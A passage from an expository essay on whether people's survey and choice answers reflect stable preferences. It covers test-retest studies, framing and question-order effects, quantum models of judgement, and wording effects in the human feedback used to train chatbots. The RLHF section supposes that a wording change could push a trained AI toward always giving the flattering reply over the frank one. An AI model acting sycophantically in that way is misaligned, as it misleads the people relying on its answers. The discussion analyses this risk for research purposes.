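As the number of questions grows, the average answers of people who respond at random cluster around zero. These people affect the correlation less and less, even though they still have no view, so a high correlation doesn't show that most people have stable opinions. Political scientists still usually rely on correlations, as Ansolabehere does for repeated measures in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*. Counting how many people stay on the same side would be a better test of Converse's claim.

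Both sides could also be right about different things. Converse thought each issue had its own limited public, so a person might have a firm view on school desegregation and none on foreign aid. That person's average over twenty questions could show a stable leaning to the left or right, but a pollster couldn't use it to work out what they think of a particular housing bill.

Averaging also removes only errors that differ from one question to the next. Acquiescence, for instance, makes people's values look very stable if agreement always counts towards the same side. Good questionnaires therefore include statements worded in both directions.

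### Moral judgements a week apart

Inventories of broad values also rely on averaging several answers into each score. Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire does this for ten values, such as security and benevolence, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire does it for concern about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites two studies in which people completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice. The correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity in one study, and from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity in the other. So people largely keep their place relative to others, but even scores based on several statements change a good deal.

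Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, including the footbridge case, and asked whether the agent should do it, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). The same people rated the dilemmas again about a week later, and once more a week after that. Of the people who passed an attention check, 288 completed the first two rounds and 241 completed all three.

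Between the first two rounds, 49 percent of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Between the second and third, 43 percent changed and 12 percent crossed. Ratings of the same dilemma correlated at 0.66 on average between the first two rounds and 0.74 between the second and third. They were about as stable as the questionnaire scores, even though each of those scores combines several answers, so dilemmas don't seem to produce unusually unstable judgements.

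In the second round, each person saw the dilemmas in the same order as before, with only the characters' names changed. Even so, about one judgement in seven moved to the other side of the scale. When a study asks the same person two versions of a question, the difference in wording may therefore not explain every change in their answers. Some of the 51 percent of Americans who contradicted themselves on immigration in Morris' poll might also have done so if he had asked them the same version twice.

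The changes were also spread across more people than Converse's two-group model would predict, and most people seem to be slightly unstable about cases like these. If one group had answered all six dilemmas at random and everyone else had held firm views, about 72 percent of participants would never have switched sides of the scale between the first two rounds. Only 46 percent never did, while 33 percent switched once and 21 percent more than once. Those figures are close to the 40, 40 and 20 percent expected if every person had the same 14 percent chance of switching on each dilemma.

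A change of mind isn't necessarily a defect if the person had a reason for it, so in the third round Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on any. Sixteen percent said it had, and they accounted for only 19 percent of the judgements that crossed the scale. Questionnaires on open-mindedness and reflectiveness did little to predict who changed.

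Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue that the changes didn't last, because judgements that had crossed the scale once were more likely than others to cross it again. But most of them could still have stayed where they were. Their odds of crossing again were about five times as high as for other judgements. With 12 percent of all judgements crossing in the final week, that implies that roughly a third of the earlier crossings were reversed. Random errors around a fixed view would have reversed about half. The estimate is rough, because the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, but it is consistent with some lasting change. People may have reconsidered, or remembered their newer answer and repeated it.

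### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Some economists have tried to find out which of their own answers people stand by when they see both. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same gambles presented in several forms. For one pair of gambles, 25 percent of students chose the first option when the risks unfolded in stages, but 43 percent did when the screen showed the overall probabilities.

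The researchers then put a student's two choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could keep both, change either one, or change both. To check whether students were changing answers just because someone had asked, the researchers also showed them pairs that were already consistent.

The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 percent of their inconsistent pairs to make them consistent, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that were already consistent. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. Circular rankings, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of the possible cases. Some but not all of the inconsistencies had come back by the start of the second session.

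The revisions had no strong common direction. Riskier options became slightly more popular, but the imprecise estimates of average risk aversion showed no systematic change. Some students also chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe option, and this inconsistency was about as common at the end (14.2 percent) as at the start (13.9 percent). Benjamin and colleagues suggest that it may be a real preference, since people can reasonably care about what they gave up.

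Benjamin and colleagues interpret the other revisions as corrections of mistakes, but the reasons students gave for revising their choices make this less certain. In 46 percent of the answers, students said they had made a mistake, and in another 38 percent they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count the second reply as a better understanding of an existing preference, but taken literally it describes a new one.

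The other result comes from comparing the two sessions. If reconsideration uncovers an existing preference, students' final choices in the two sessions should match much more often than their initial ones. Agreement rose from 68.1 to 72.2 percent, and from 72.5 to 77.7 percent among students who saw the same sums of money both times. Since nearly all the choices had two options, choosing at random would produce about 50 percent agreement. The increase is real but small compared with the drop in inconsistency within the sessions. Much of the new consistency may have come from students adjusting their answers to fit together in ways they wouldn't have repeated a month later.

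Students may also have felt some pressure to be consistent. The consistent pairs don't rule this out, because a student who is already consistent has nothing to fix. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) designed a better check in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, using real money and 110 people, most of them students. The researchers first offered people simple rules that could choose between lotteries for them. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you get A over C. Each sensible rule had an opposite, such as getting C over A from the same two choices. People accepted the sensible rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposite ones about 10 percent.

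They then chose between lotteries themselves, and broke the rules they had accepted about as often as people who hadn't accepted them. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, or leave things as they were:

| Kind of rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
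| Sensible | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

If people had revised only to please the researchers or to match whatever rule they had accepted, the two rows should be similar. The 20 percent in the second row suggests that these motives have some influence, although the few people who accepted an absurd rule may have been unusually confused or eager to please.

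The conflicts people left alone don't all show a considered preference either. One sensible rule was to choose the lottery with the better chance of winning more than any given amount. Ninety percent of people accepted this rule, but when their choices broke it, they left the conflict in place 49 percent of the time and changed their choice only 29 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people found such rules hard to apply or were tired of revising.

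### Discussion and balanced briefings

Economists can show people their inconsistencies because the two gambles are mathematically the same. Political questions usually allow no such proof, and the most common way to get a more considered answer is to give people information and time to talk. In a *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire and receives a briefing with arguments on several sides. They then discuss the issues in moderated small groups, put questions to experts and politicians, and answer the questionnaire again.

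Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes changed their minds about a moral belief when given a compelling argument against it. But people who change their answers after discussion could be correcting a view they already held or forming one for the first time.

A deliberative poll on two subjects could help show whether discussion mostly helps people form new views. Suppose the residents of a town discuss whether to expand the local airport, which they have argued over for years, and whether to share tax revenue with neighbouring towns, which few of them have thought about. If they are mostly forming new views, their answers about revenue sharing should change much more than their answers about the airport. That result wouldn't be conclusive, though, because they would also have more to learn about revenue sharing.

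The main objection is that the organisers frame the briefing by deciding which options are considered, which arguments count as the main ones and who speaks for each side. The experiments on political framing found that competing frames weaken each other, but someone still has to choose the frames. Fishkin's polls try to deal with this by having advisers from opposing camps approve the briefing. That should remove open bias, but it can't ensure fair treatment of a position that none of the advisers holds. A stronger check would be to have two separate committees write balanced briefings on the same issue, and to assign participants at random to one briefing or the other. If both groups reached similar conclusions, participants' own thinking would have mattered more than which briefing they received.

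Time to think does not by itself remove order effects. Philosophers told to consider both sides of a trolley case were just as influenced by the order of the cases as those who weren't.

### Whether the second answer deserves more weight

Nielsen and Rehbeck defend revised answers by arguing that people have strictly more information when they revise, since they can see both their choices and what a rule implies for them. This argument is convincing when one of the answers is a plain mistake. Someone who picks the lottery with worse chances and then notices the error has no reason to go back, and a pension adviser who relied on that first choice would serve them badly.

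The argument is weaker when both answers are defensible, because the researcher still decides which two answers to compare and which principle is supposed to connect them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three other ways of finding risky choices that people could improve: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether they behave the same way on a related task that has a right answer. The three methods picked out different choices and led to different conclusions about which attitudes to risk were legitimate. An adviser who wanted to respect only a client's considered preferences would get different instructions depending on the method.

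A revised answer deserves more weight if the person can say what was wrong with the first one, and if they give it again weeks later when nobody is pointing out an inconsistency. Few studies have checked whether people repeat their revised answers in this way, and the modest agreement between the sessions at Cornell suggests that many would not. When people revise an answer because they have settled a conflict between two things they care about, there is a good case for acting on the new answer, since it is now what they want. But it is poor evidence of what they valued before the researcher asked.

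## What can be inferred when answers depend on the question

Researchers often cannot ask people to reconsider. A pollster may have only two conflicting sets of answers, and a pension fund may know only that more employees save when enrolment is automatic. Economists have developed several rules for drawing conclusions from such data without first deciding which answer to trust.

### Choices that hold in every frame

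In *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein set out a general way to describe choices that depend on how the options are presented. Standard theory treats a choice as depending only on the set of options, *A*. Salant and Rubinstein add a frame, *f*, which is anything about the presentation that shouldn't matter to a rational assessment of the options, such as their order in a list or which one is the default. Their model therefore allows a person to choose differently from the same set in two frames.

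Suppose someone reads down a list of flats and takes the first one that is good enough. If an economist sees many of these choices but not the order of the lists, the person will seem indifferent among all the flats that are good enough. That is a fair conclusion about what the choices reveal, even if the person likes some of those flats better than others.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule for judging what is better for a person whose choices depend on the frame. Option *x* counts as better than option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any frame. The rule can't rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. The person has to choose something when all three are available, and the rule can't rank either of the other two above the option they choose.

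But the rule leaves many pairs unranked. In the 1948 reporters experiment, it gives no ranking for anyone whose answer would have depended on the order of the questions, which was between 36 and 90 percent of people. Or suppose a shopper would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number, and up to $56 after thinking of a high one. Under the rule, the keyboard is worth more than $16 and less than $56 to them only in the weak sense that no frame contradicts it. The rule doesn't determine whether they should buy it for $30.

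Under this rule, testing more frames can remove a ranking but never restore one. The rule also doesn't allow for mistakes. Someone who prefers *x* but accidentally picks *y* 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of picking *y* at least once in 20 choices, and a single such choice stops the rule from ranking the pair.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let researchers discard choices that rest on a mistake about the facts. If an American in London looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, that isn't evidence that he wanted to be hit. This approach works less well for the disease problem, where neither version contains a false statement. A researcher who discards answers to the "lives lost" version has to explain why the people who read it were more mistaken than those who read about lives saved.

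### Estimating what consistent respondents want

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) ask what share of the people who would choose the same option in both frames prefer a given option. In the reporters experiment, 73 percent said yes when the American question came first and 37 percent when it came second. If hearing the American question first can move people only towards yes, then 37 percent would say yes in either order, 27 percent would say no in either order, and the answers of the other 36 percent depend on the order. The consistent respondents make up 64 percent of the sample, and 58 percent of them (37/64) say yes. The same calculation for 1980 gives about 70 percent.

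This estimate depends on four assumptions. The two groups must contain a similar mix of people, which a split ballot achieves through random assignment. The order must not affect which answer is right for the person, so the method fails if respondents took the second question to be about an exchange of reporters. People who would give the same answer in either order must be reporting what they want. The order must shift answers in only one direction.

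The last assumption matters less than one might expect. If some people move the other way, the share who say yes in both orders, *c*, can be anything from 10 to 37 percent, and the share who say no in both orders is *c* minus 10 points. Consistent yeses therefore always outnumber consistent noes, and 58 percent becomes the minimum share of consistent respondents who say yes.

The assumption about consistent respondents is more fragile, because someone who says yes to everything is also consistent. If about 10 percent of respondents said yes out of habit, that could explain the Ipsos poll on national service. If 10 percent of the 1948 sample did the same, 27 percent would have a settled yes and 27 percent a settled no, leaving no majority in favour.

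Goldin and Reck's estimate also leaves out the 36 percent whose answers depended on the order. These people probably differ from the rest, because more of them care about both press freedom and national security. Support in the whole sample would be 73 percent if they all really favoured admission and 37 percent if they all opposed it.

To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck suggest studying how people's preferences vary with their sensitivity to the frame. Suppose a pollster gave some people more time to think, and 45 percent of them said yes in one order and 71 percent in the other. Now 45 percent say yes in either order and 29 percent say no in either order. The extra time has made another 10 percent of people consistent, and eight in ten of them say yes. If the remaining 26 percent would split the same way, support in the whole population would be about 66 percent.

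That last step assumes that extra time helps people report a preference they already have. If people instead construct their preferences as they answer, time to think is another frame, and the 66 percent would describe what people come to want when they have more time. The people who still change their answers may also be the most conflicted, and have no preference for the pollster to estimate by extrapolation.

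### A quantum model of question order

Some psychologists think people have no definite answer until someone asks, and they describe this with the mathematics of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In physics, measuring one property of a particle can disturb another, so the order of measurements matters. These psychologists think a question can disturb an opinion in a similar way.

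Their standard example is a 1997 Gallup poll that asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and half heard the one about Gore first. These are the results for people who answered yes or no to both, as given by Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*:

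| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes for Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Yes for Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Same answer to both** | **77.9%** | **77.6%** |

Yes answers for Clinton rose from 53 percent when the question about him came first to 59 percent when it came second, while those for Gore fell from 76 to 67 percent. The gap between them shrank from 23 points to 8.

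In the simplest version of the model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet of paper. The Clinton question is a pair of lines at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The Gore question is another such pair, rotated by some angle. A person answers in three steps:

1. The arrow casts a shadow on each of the two lines for the question, and the squared length of each shadow is the probability of that answer. The two squares add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem.
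2. Once the person has answered, the arrow swings round to lie along the line for that answer.
3. The next question starts from the new position.

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with an arrow that gives Clinton a 70 percent chance of a yes and Gore a 96 percent chance when each is asked about first. The yes and no lines for Clinton are 45 degrees from those for Gore. Either first answer therefore leaves the arrow halfway between yes and no on the other question, so each man has a 50 percent chance of a yes when he is asked about second.

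In the model, if the pairs of lines are an angle φ apart, the chance that the second answer matches the first is cos²φ, wherever the arrow starts and whichever question comes first. So the share of people who give matching answers must be the same in both orders.

The prediction also holds with more dimensions, where each answer covers a plane or larger space instead of a line. Let *A* and *B* stand for the operations that cast the arrow's shadow on the yes answers to the two questions. If question A comes first, the probability of two matching answers is the average value, for that arrow, of

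*ABA* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)(1 − *A*) = 1 − *A* − *B* + *AB* + *BA*

The two sides are equal because casting a shadow twice is the same as casting it once, so *AA* = *A*. Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Wang and Busemeyer call the resulting prediction the QQ equality, and the Clinton–Gore poll fits it to within 0.3 points.

The flat version doesn't fit the same data, though, because it requires people to follow a yes with a yes as often as they follow a no with a no. Of those who said yes to Clinton, 92 percent then said yes to Gore, but only 62 percent of those who said no to Clinton also said no to Gore. Any quantum model that fits the poll therefore needs more dimensions, which also give it more freedom to fit other results.

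### How strong the test is

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments, and it held in five of the six. The exception was a poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, in which 66 percent gave matching answers in one order and 81 percent in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality shouldn't apply to this poll, because the interviewer explained the charges against each player before asking about him, which gave respondents new information between the two questions. Their argument is reasonable, and a pollster could test it by repeating the poll with both explanations at the start.

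Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, then tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and reported strong support for it. The number of surveys matters because one survey is a weak test. With the group sizes in the Clinton–Gore poll, the difference between the two matching shares has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so agreement to within 0.3 points was partly luck. The equality also holds automatically if question order doesn't affect the answers, so only surveys with a real order effect can test the model.

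When a model predicts an exact relationship in advance and the data match it this closely, the match is evidence for the model. It is still unclear whether other models predict the same relationship.

### Classical explanations of the same pattern

Some writers make the much stronger claim that order effects alone rule out ordinary probability theory. Brody (2024), in *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, makes this argument about the Ipsos poll, in which 45 percent favoured national service after one series of questions and 34 percent after another. Brody writes the probability of a yes as an average over the possible answers to the first series, then as an average over the possible answers to the second. Probability theory requires the two averages to be equal, and they aren't.

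But this requirement applies only if both averages describe the same situation. If 60 percent of patients recover with a drug and 40 percent recover without it, the difference doesn't contradict probability theory. Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents alike before they hear any questions, but the questions can then affect them differently. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira and de Barros, 2021) makes the same point by treating the two orders as different experiments, each with its own probabilities.

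Wang and Busemeyer accept that ordinary probability theory can describe order effects in this way. They object that it only redescribes the data, because it allows any difference between the two orders and gives no reason to expect the share of people who answer both questions the same way to be equal in each. This is the better argument for the quantum model, and answering it requires a classical model that predicts the equality.

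In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) present classical "repeat-choice" models, in which some people repeat an earlier response. They report that these models predict the equality exactly, or make it very likely, and fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model does.

Question order can affect answers even when everyone has a definite view before the interview. Suppose that 48 percent of people trust both Clinton and Gore, 5 percent trust only Clinton, 28 percent trust only Gore, and 19 percent trust neither. Two thirds of each group answer both questions accurately. The other third answer the first question accurately and then repeat that answer for the second. In either order, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 67 percent, or 78 percent.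 This hypothetical population reproduces every figure in the Clinton–Gore table to within 1.3 points.

This example can only account for answers to the two questions becoming more alike, so it can't explain the results of a 1996 Gallup poll. Gallup asked people how many whites dislike blacks and how many blacks dislike whites, and the share answering "many" or "almost all" was higher for whichever question came second. Explaining that pattern requires another type of respondent.

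In a model by Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov, every person starts with a definite belief about each question, but the order of the questions can still affect the answers. The model uses a more general form of quantum theory, and *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two others. Some people in the model never change their beliefs. Others change their second belief, if necessary, to agree with the answer they have just given, and a third type change it to disagree with that answer. Someone of the third type who would say no to either question if it came first will say yes to whichever comes second, which is the pattern in the 1996 poll.

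The equality follows because question order never affects whether a person's two answers match. People who don't change their beliefs give the same two answers whichever question comes first, people who seek agreement always give matching answers, and people who seek disagreement never do. So even some quantum models reproduce the equality without assuming that opinions are indefinite beforehand.

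Some classical models do worse. In Moreira and de Barros' own model, answering a question makes people update their beliefs, and the equality holds only in special cases. If people who trust one man tend to trust the other, and 53 percent trust Clinton, the model predicts that trust in Gore should be slightly higher after the Clinton question, but it was 9 points lower.

Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in Probabilistic Reasoning*, explain the equality using a model that combines ordinary probability with random noise and in which the first question primes the answer to the second. They also point to other regularities that the quantum model doesn't explain. For example, when people estimate the chances that it will be cold, rainy, both, and at least one of the two, the first two estimates add up to about the same as the last two, as probability theory requires, because the errors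 nearly cancel out.

### Asking the first question again

A better test of whether people have definite opinions is to ask about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. In the standard quantum model, the Gore question disturbs the opinion of Clinton just given. If 78 percent of people give matching answers about Clinton and Gore, the flat version of the model implies that about 35 percent would change their answer about Clinton when asked again a minute or so later.

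Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argued that people usually repeat their answer to a question, even after answering another one in between, and that the standard quantum model can't account for both this repetition and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, replied with an experiment on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported that the results supported the standard model's prediction. Busemeyer and colleagues describe some people changing their answer and others repeating it.

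People change their answers to moral dilemmas from one week to the next even when the questions stay the same, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a quantum effect. The test needs a control group who answer an unrelated question in between, and only changes beyond those seen in that group would support the model. Even these extra changes could come from classical respondents who learn something from the second question and reconsider the first.

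Wang told Inside Science that opinions on complex issues are cobbled together according to the situation, not hard-wired. That may be true, and the quantum model is one precise way to state it. But the survey data don't favour that model over ones in which people have definite views and some adjust their second answer, so the equality doesn't show whether people construct their views when asked or give distorted reports of views they already hold.

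### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in their 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that this difficulty also arises outside surveys. The paper is about AI systems meant to infer what people want from what they do. Such a system has to separate people's values from the way they act on them, which may involve mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of values can fit the same behaviour if the system can assume the right kind of mistakes.

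Take someone who would refuse Communist reporters when that question comes first and admit them when it comes second. All of these explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they turn it into an answer |
|---|---|
| To admit the reporters | The word "Communist" causes a reflex refusal, unless fairness has already come up |
| To refuse the reporters | They say yes when a no would look unfair |
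| To say no if asked first and yes if asked second | They make no mistakes |
| Nothing in particular | They answer out of habit |
| To say yes if asked first and no if asked second | They always do the opposite of what they want |

More experiments would not help, because the proof holds even if the system knows what the person would do in every possible situation. When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here too. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows contain almost nothing else, since they only add a short instruction to a description of the behaviour, such as "this is exactly what the person wants". The explanations in the first two rows must also specify which part of the behaviour is a mistake, so they are likely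 to be longer.

Simplicity therefore doesn't reliably favour the explanations most people find sensible, and it may favour absurd ones. It is also a poor way to distinguish a person who pursues their values perfectly from one who has the opposite values and always fails.

Values may still be knowable despite this result, but researchers need assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and they can't get these from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time, for instance that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake, or that a calm and well-informed person is a better guide to their own wishes than the same person in a panic. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent respondents say what they want.

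Evidence becomes useful again once researchers make an assumption of this kind. Suppose a researcher assumes that people report their views more honestly when nobody can identify them. If the person in the table still says yes to the second question on an anonymous form, that counts against the explanation in the second row, that they say yes to avoid looking unfair. Someone who rejects the assumption can still keep that explanation by supposing, for example, that people dislike looking unfair even to themselves. Researchers should therefore state which assumption they use and check whether their conclusion holds under a different one.

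### Whether there is a preference behind the frames

Economists who adjust for mistakes in people's choices usually hope to recover what those people would have chosen without the mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this *preference purification* and criticize it in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this inner chooser exists.

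"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit comes first on the counter. An economist trying to strip errors out of people's preferences wants to know what the customer would choose with flawless reasoning. But the customer may not have made a reasoning error. Seeing the cake first made them want it, and logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake. A perfect reasoner with ordinary human desires might still choose according to the position of the food.

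The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. A doctor who thinks a patient has misunderstood an operation's risks can ask what the patient would choose if they understood those risks. That question makes sense even if the patient's wishes have no hidden, perfectly rational source.

Some philosophers define a person's good as what an idealised version of that person would want for them. In a 1986 example from Peter Railton, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and that preference seems a better guide to his good than the craving.

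Idealisation works well for Lonnie because the fact he lacks favours one choice. The American in 1948 isn't missing a fact like that. Learning that Russia admits American reporters might help, but they would still have to weigh press freedom against security, and more information may not settle how to do so.

Full information may even bring back the order effect. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a person who sampled several ways of life to compare them would experience the later ones in light of the earlier ones. Someone who lived as a monk and then as a banker might rank the two lives differently from someone who lived them in the opposite order. Erasing the person's memory between lives would remove this influence, but then they would have to compare lives they couldn't remember, or recover all the memories at once and hope that the order no longer mattered.

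Evidence can partly settle the dispute. If different reasonable ways of informing people and giving them time to think lead to the same answer, it makes little practical difference whether they already held that answer. If the answers differ, purification produces no single result, and Sugden's scepticism about the inner chooser looks justified for that question. The same person could have a recoverable preference between two pension plans but none about Communist reporters.

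Sugden proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time they choose, instead of looking for purified preferences. This suits a cafeteria, which can offer both cake and fruit. It helps less with a public decision, because a government can't admit the reporters for some citizens and refuse them for others. The government could report that support is between 37 and 73 percent and decide on other grounds. If it needs a single figure, someone has to decide which question comes first, and that decision has more influence when an AI system makes it separately for each person.

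## Wording and order effects in the human answers used to train AI

AI companies already choose questions for large numbers of people, because they train chatbots partly on human answers. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has three steps:

1. The AI writes two or more replies to the same request, and people either say which they prefer or rate each one.
2. Developers fit a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. They adjust it until the scores predict people's answers as well as possible.
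3. They train the AI to write replies that get high scores.

People answer questions only in the first step. But the reward model also scores replies that nobody has rated, so a wording effect in those answers can change how the AI behaves on subjects the raters never saw.

### How a wording effect becomes a score

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, give the usual formula for learning from comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, *d*:

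probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*)

If a share *p* of people choose A, the model fits best when this probability equals *p*, which makes the difference in scores

*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose reply A is flattering and reply B is frank. One form asks which reply is more useful, and another asks which reply people like better. The second wording moves 10 percent of the comparisons to the flattering reply. The effect on the scores depends on how popular that reply was to begin with:

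| Prefer the flattering reply, "useful" | Prefer it, "like better" | Its lead in score, "useful" | Its lead in score, "like better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 95% | 1.73 | 2.94 |

The wording matters most in the first row, even though the scores move least there, because it changes which reply scores higher. An AI that always gave the higher-scoring reply would be frank every time after training on the first form and flattering every time after training on the second. Developers usually limit how far training can move the AI from its starting point, so the real change would be less abrupt. Training can still turn a 10-point difference in answers into a much larger difference in behaviour.

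Collecting more answers on the same form makes the result more precise but doesn't show how people would have answered the question about usefulness. If 55 percent of 100 comparisons favor the flattering reply, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the developer can't be sure which reply is more popular. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about one point, so the developer can be confident that most people *like* the flattering reply better.

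Careless answers do less harm. If raters pressed the wrong button at random in one comparison out of ten, the 45 percent would rise only to 46 percent, and the frank reply would still lead.

### Layout and order

Some of the early evidence comes from simpler tasks in which people label text. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five screen layouts and asked them to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each one:

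| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

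The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the labels together may also have made people think harder about the difference between them. When people went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they used the second label less often than people who started with it, possibly because they were bored.

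The order of the two screens made little difference in this experiment. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, people labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3 percent when asked about it second. Beck's team reported in 2024 that the order in which people see the tweets also affects their labels.

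Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The one trained on single-screen labels was slightly worse at recognising offensive tweets, with 77 percent accuracy compared with 79 or 80 percent for the others. None of the models had an advantage in predicting labels from its own layout, although each should have had one if the models had learned different ideas of offensive language. The layouts therefore seem to have affected how often people applied a label more than what the models learned about the tweets.

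### Ratings and comparisons

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people prefer the same reply when they rate replies one at a time, from 1 to 7, as when they compare two directly. These are the results for 500 pairs of chatbot replies:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 41% |
| One shows a tie and the other a preference | 45% |
| They favour opposite replies | 14% |

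Bansal and colleagues count people's ratings and direct comparisons of the same replies as inconsistent in about 60 percent of cases, but only 14 percent are reversals, where the reply rated lower wins the comparison. Ties are common with ratings because two slightly different replies can deserve the same score.

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63 percent of the time. The two calculations combine people's answers differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format may have added little to the disagreement already present between people.

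Whether people rated or compared replies seemed to affect the results when Bansal and colleagues evaluated finished systems. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5 because they had too few human answers. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each request, and each reward model selected one. Human judges then compared the selected replies with those of a stronger system. The chatbot won 34 percent of the time without a reward model, 39 percent with the one trained on ratings and 45 percent with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the replies instead, the two reward models improved the chatbot's results about equally, by 5 and 4 points.

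A developer who asked people for comparisons would therefore choose the second reward model, while one who asked for ratings would see no reason to. But the 6-point lead comes from only 553 requests and has a margin of error of about 6 points. Ratings may also hide small differences in quality by producing more ties.

### Changing the answers on purpose

More recently, researchers have deliberately designed the questions they ask raters. For *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then watched pairs of short drives and said which path they preferred.

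That question has at least two reasonable meanings. A person could prefer the drive that has earned more points so far, or the one that shows better decisions. If a vehicle turns away from its destination to collect a coin, a rater may prefer that drive under the first meaning but not the second. The learning algorithm has to assume one meaning, and it will misinterpret the answers of raters who use the other.

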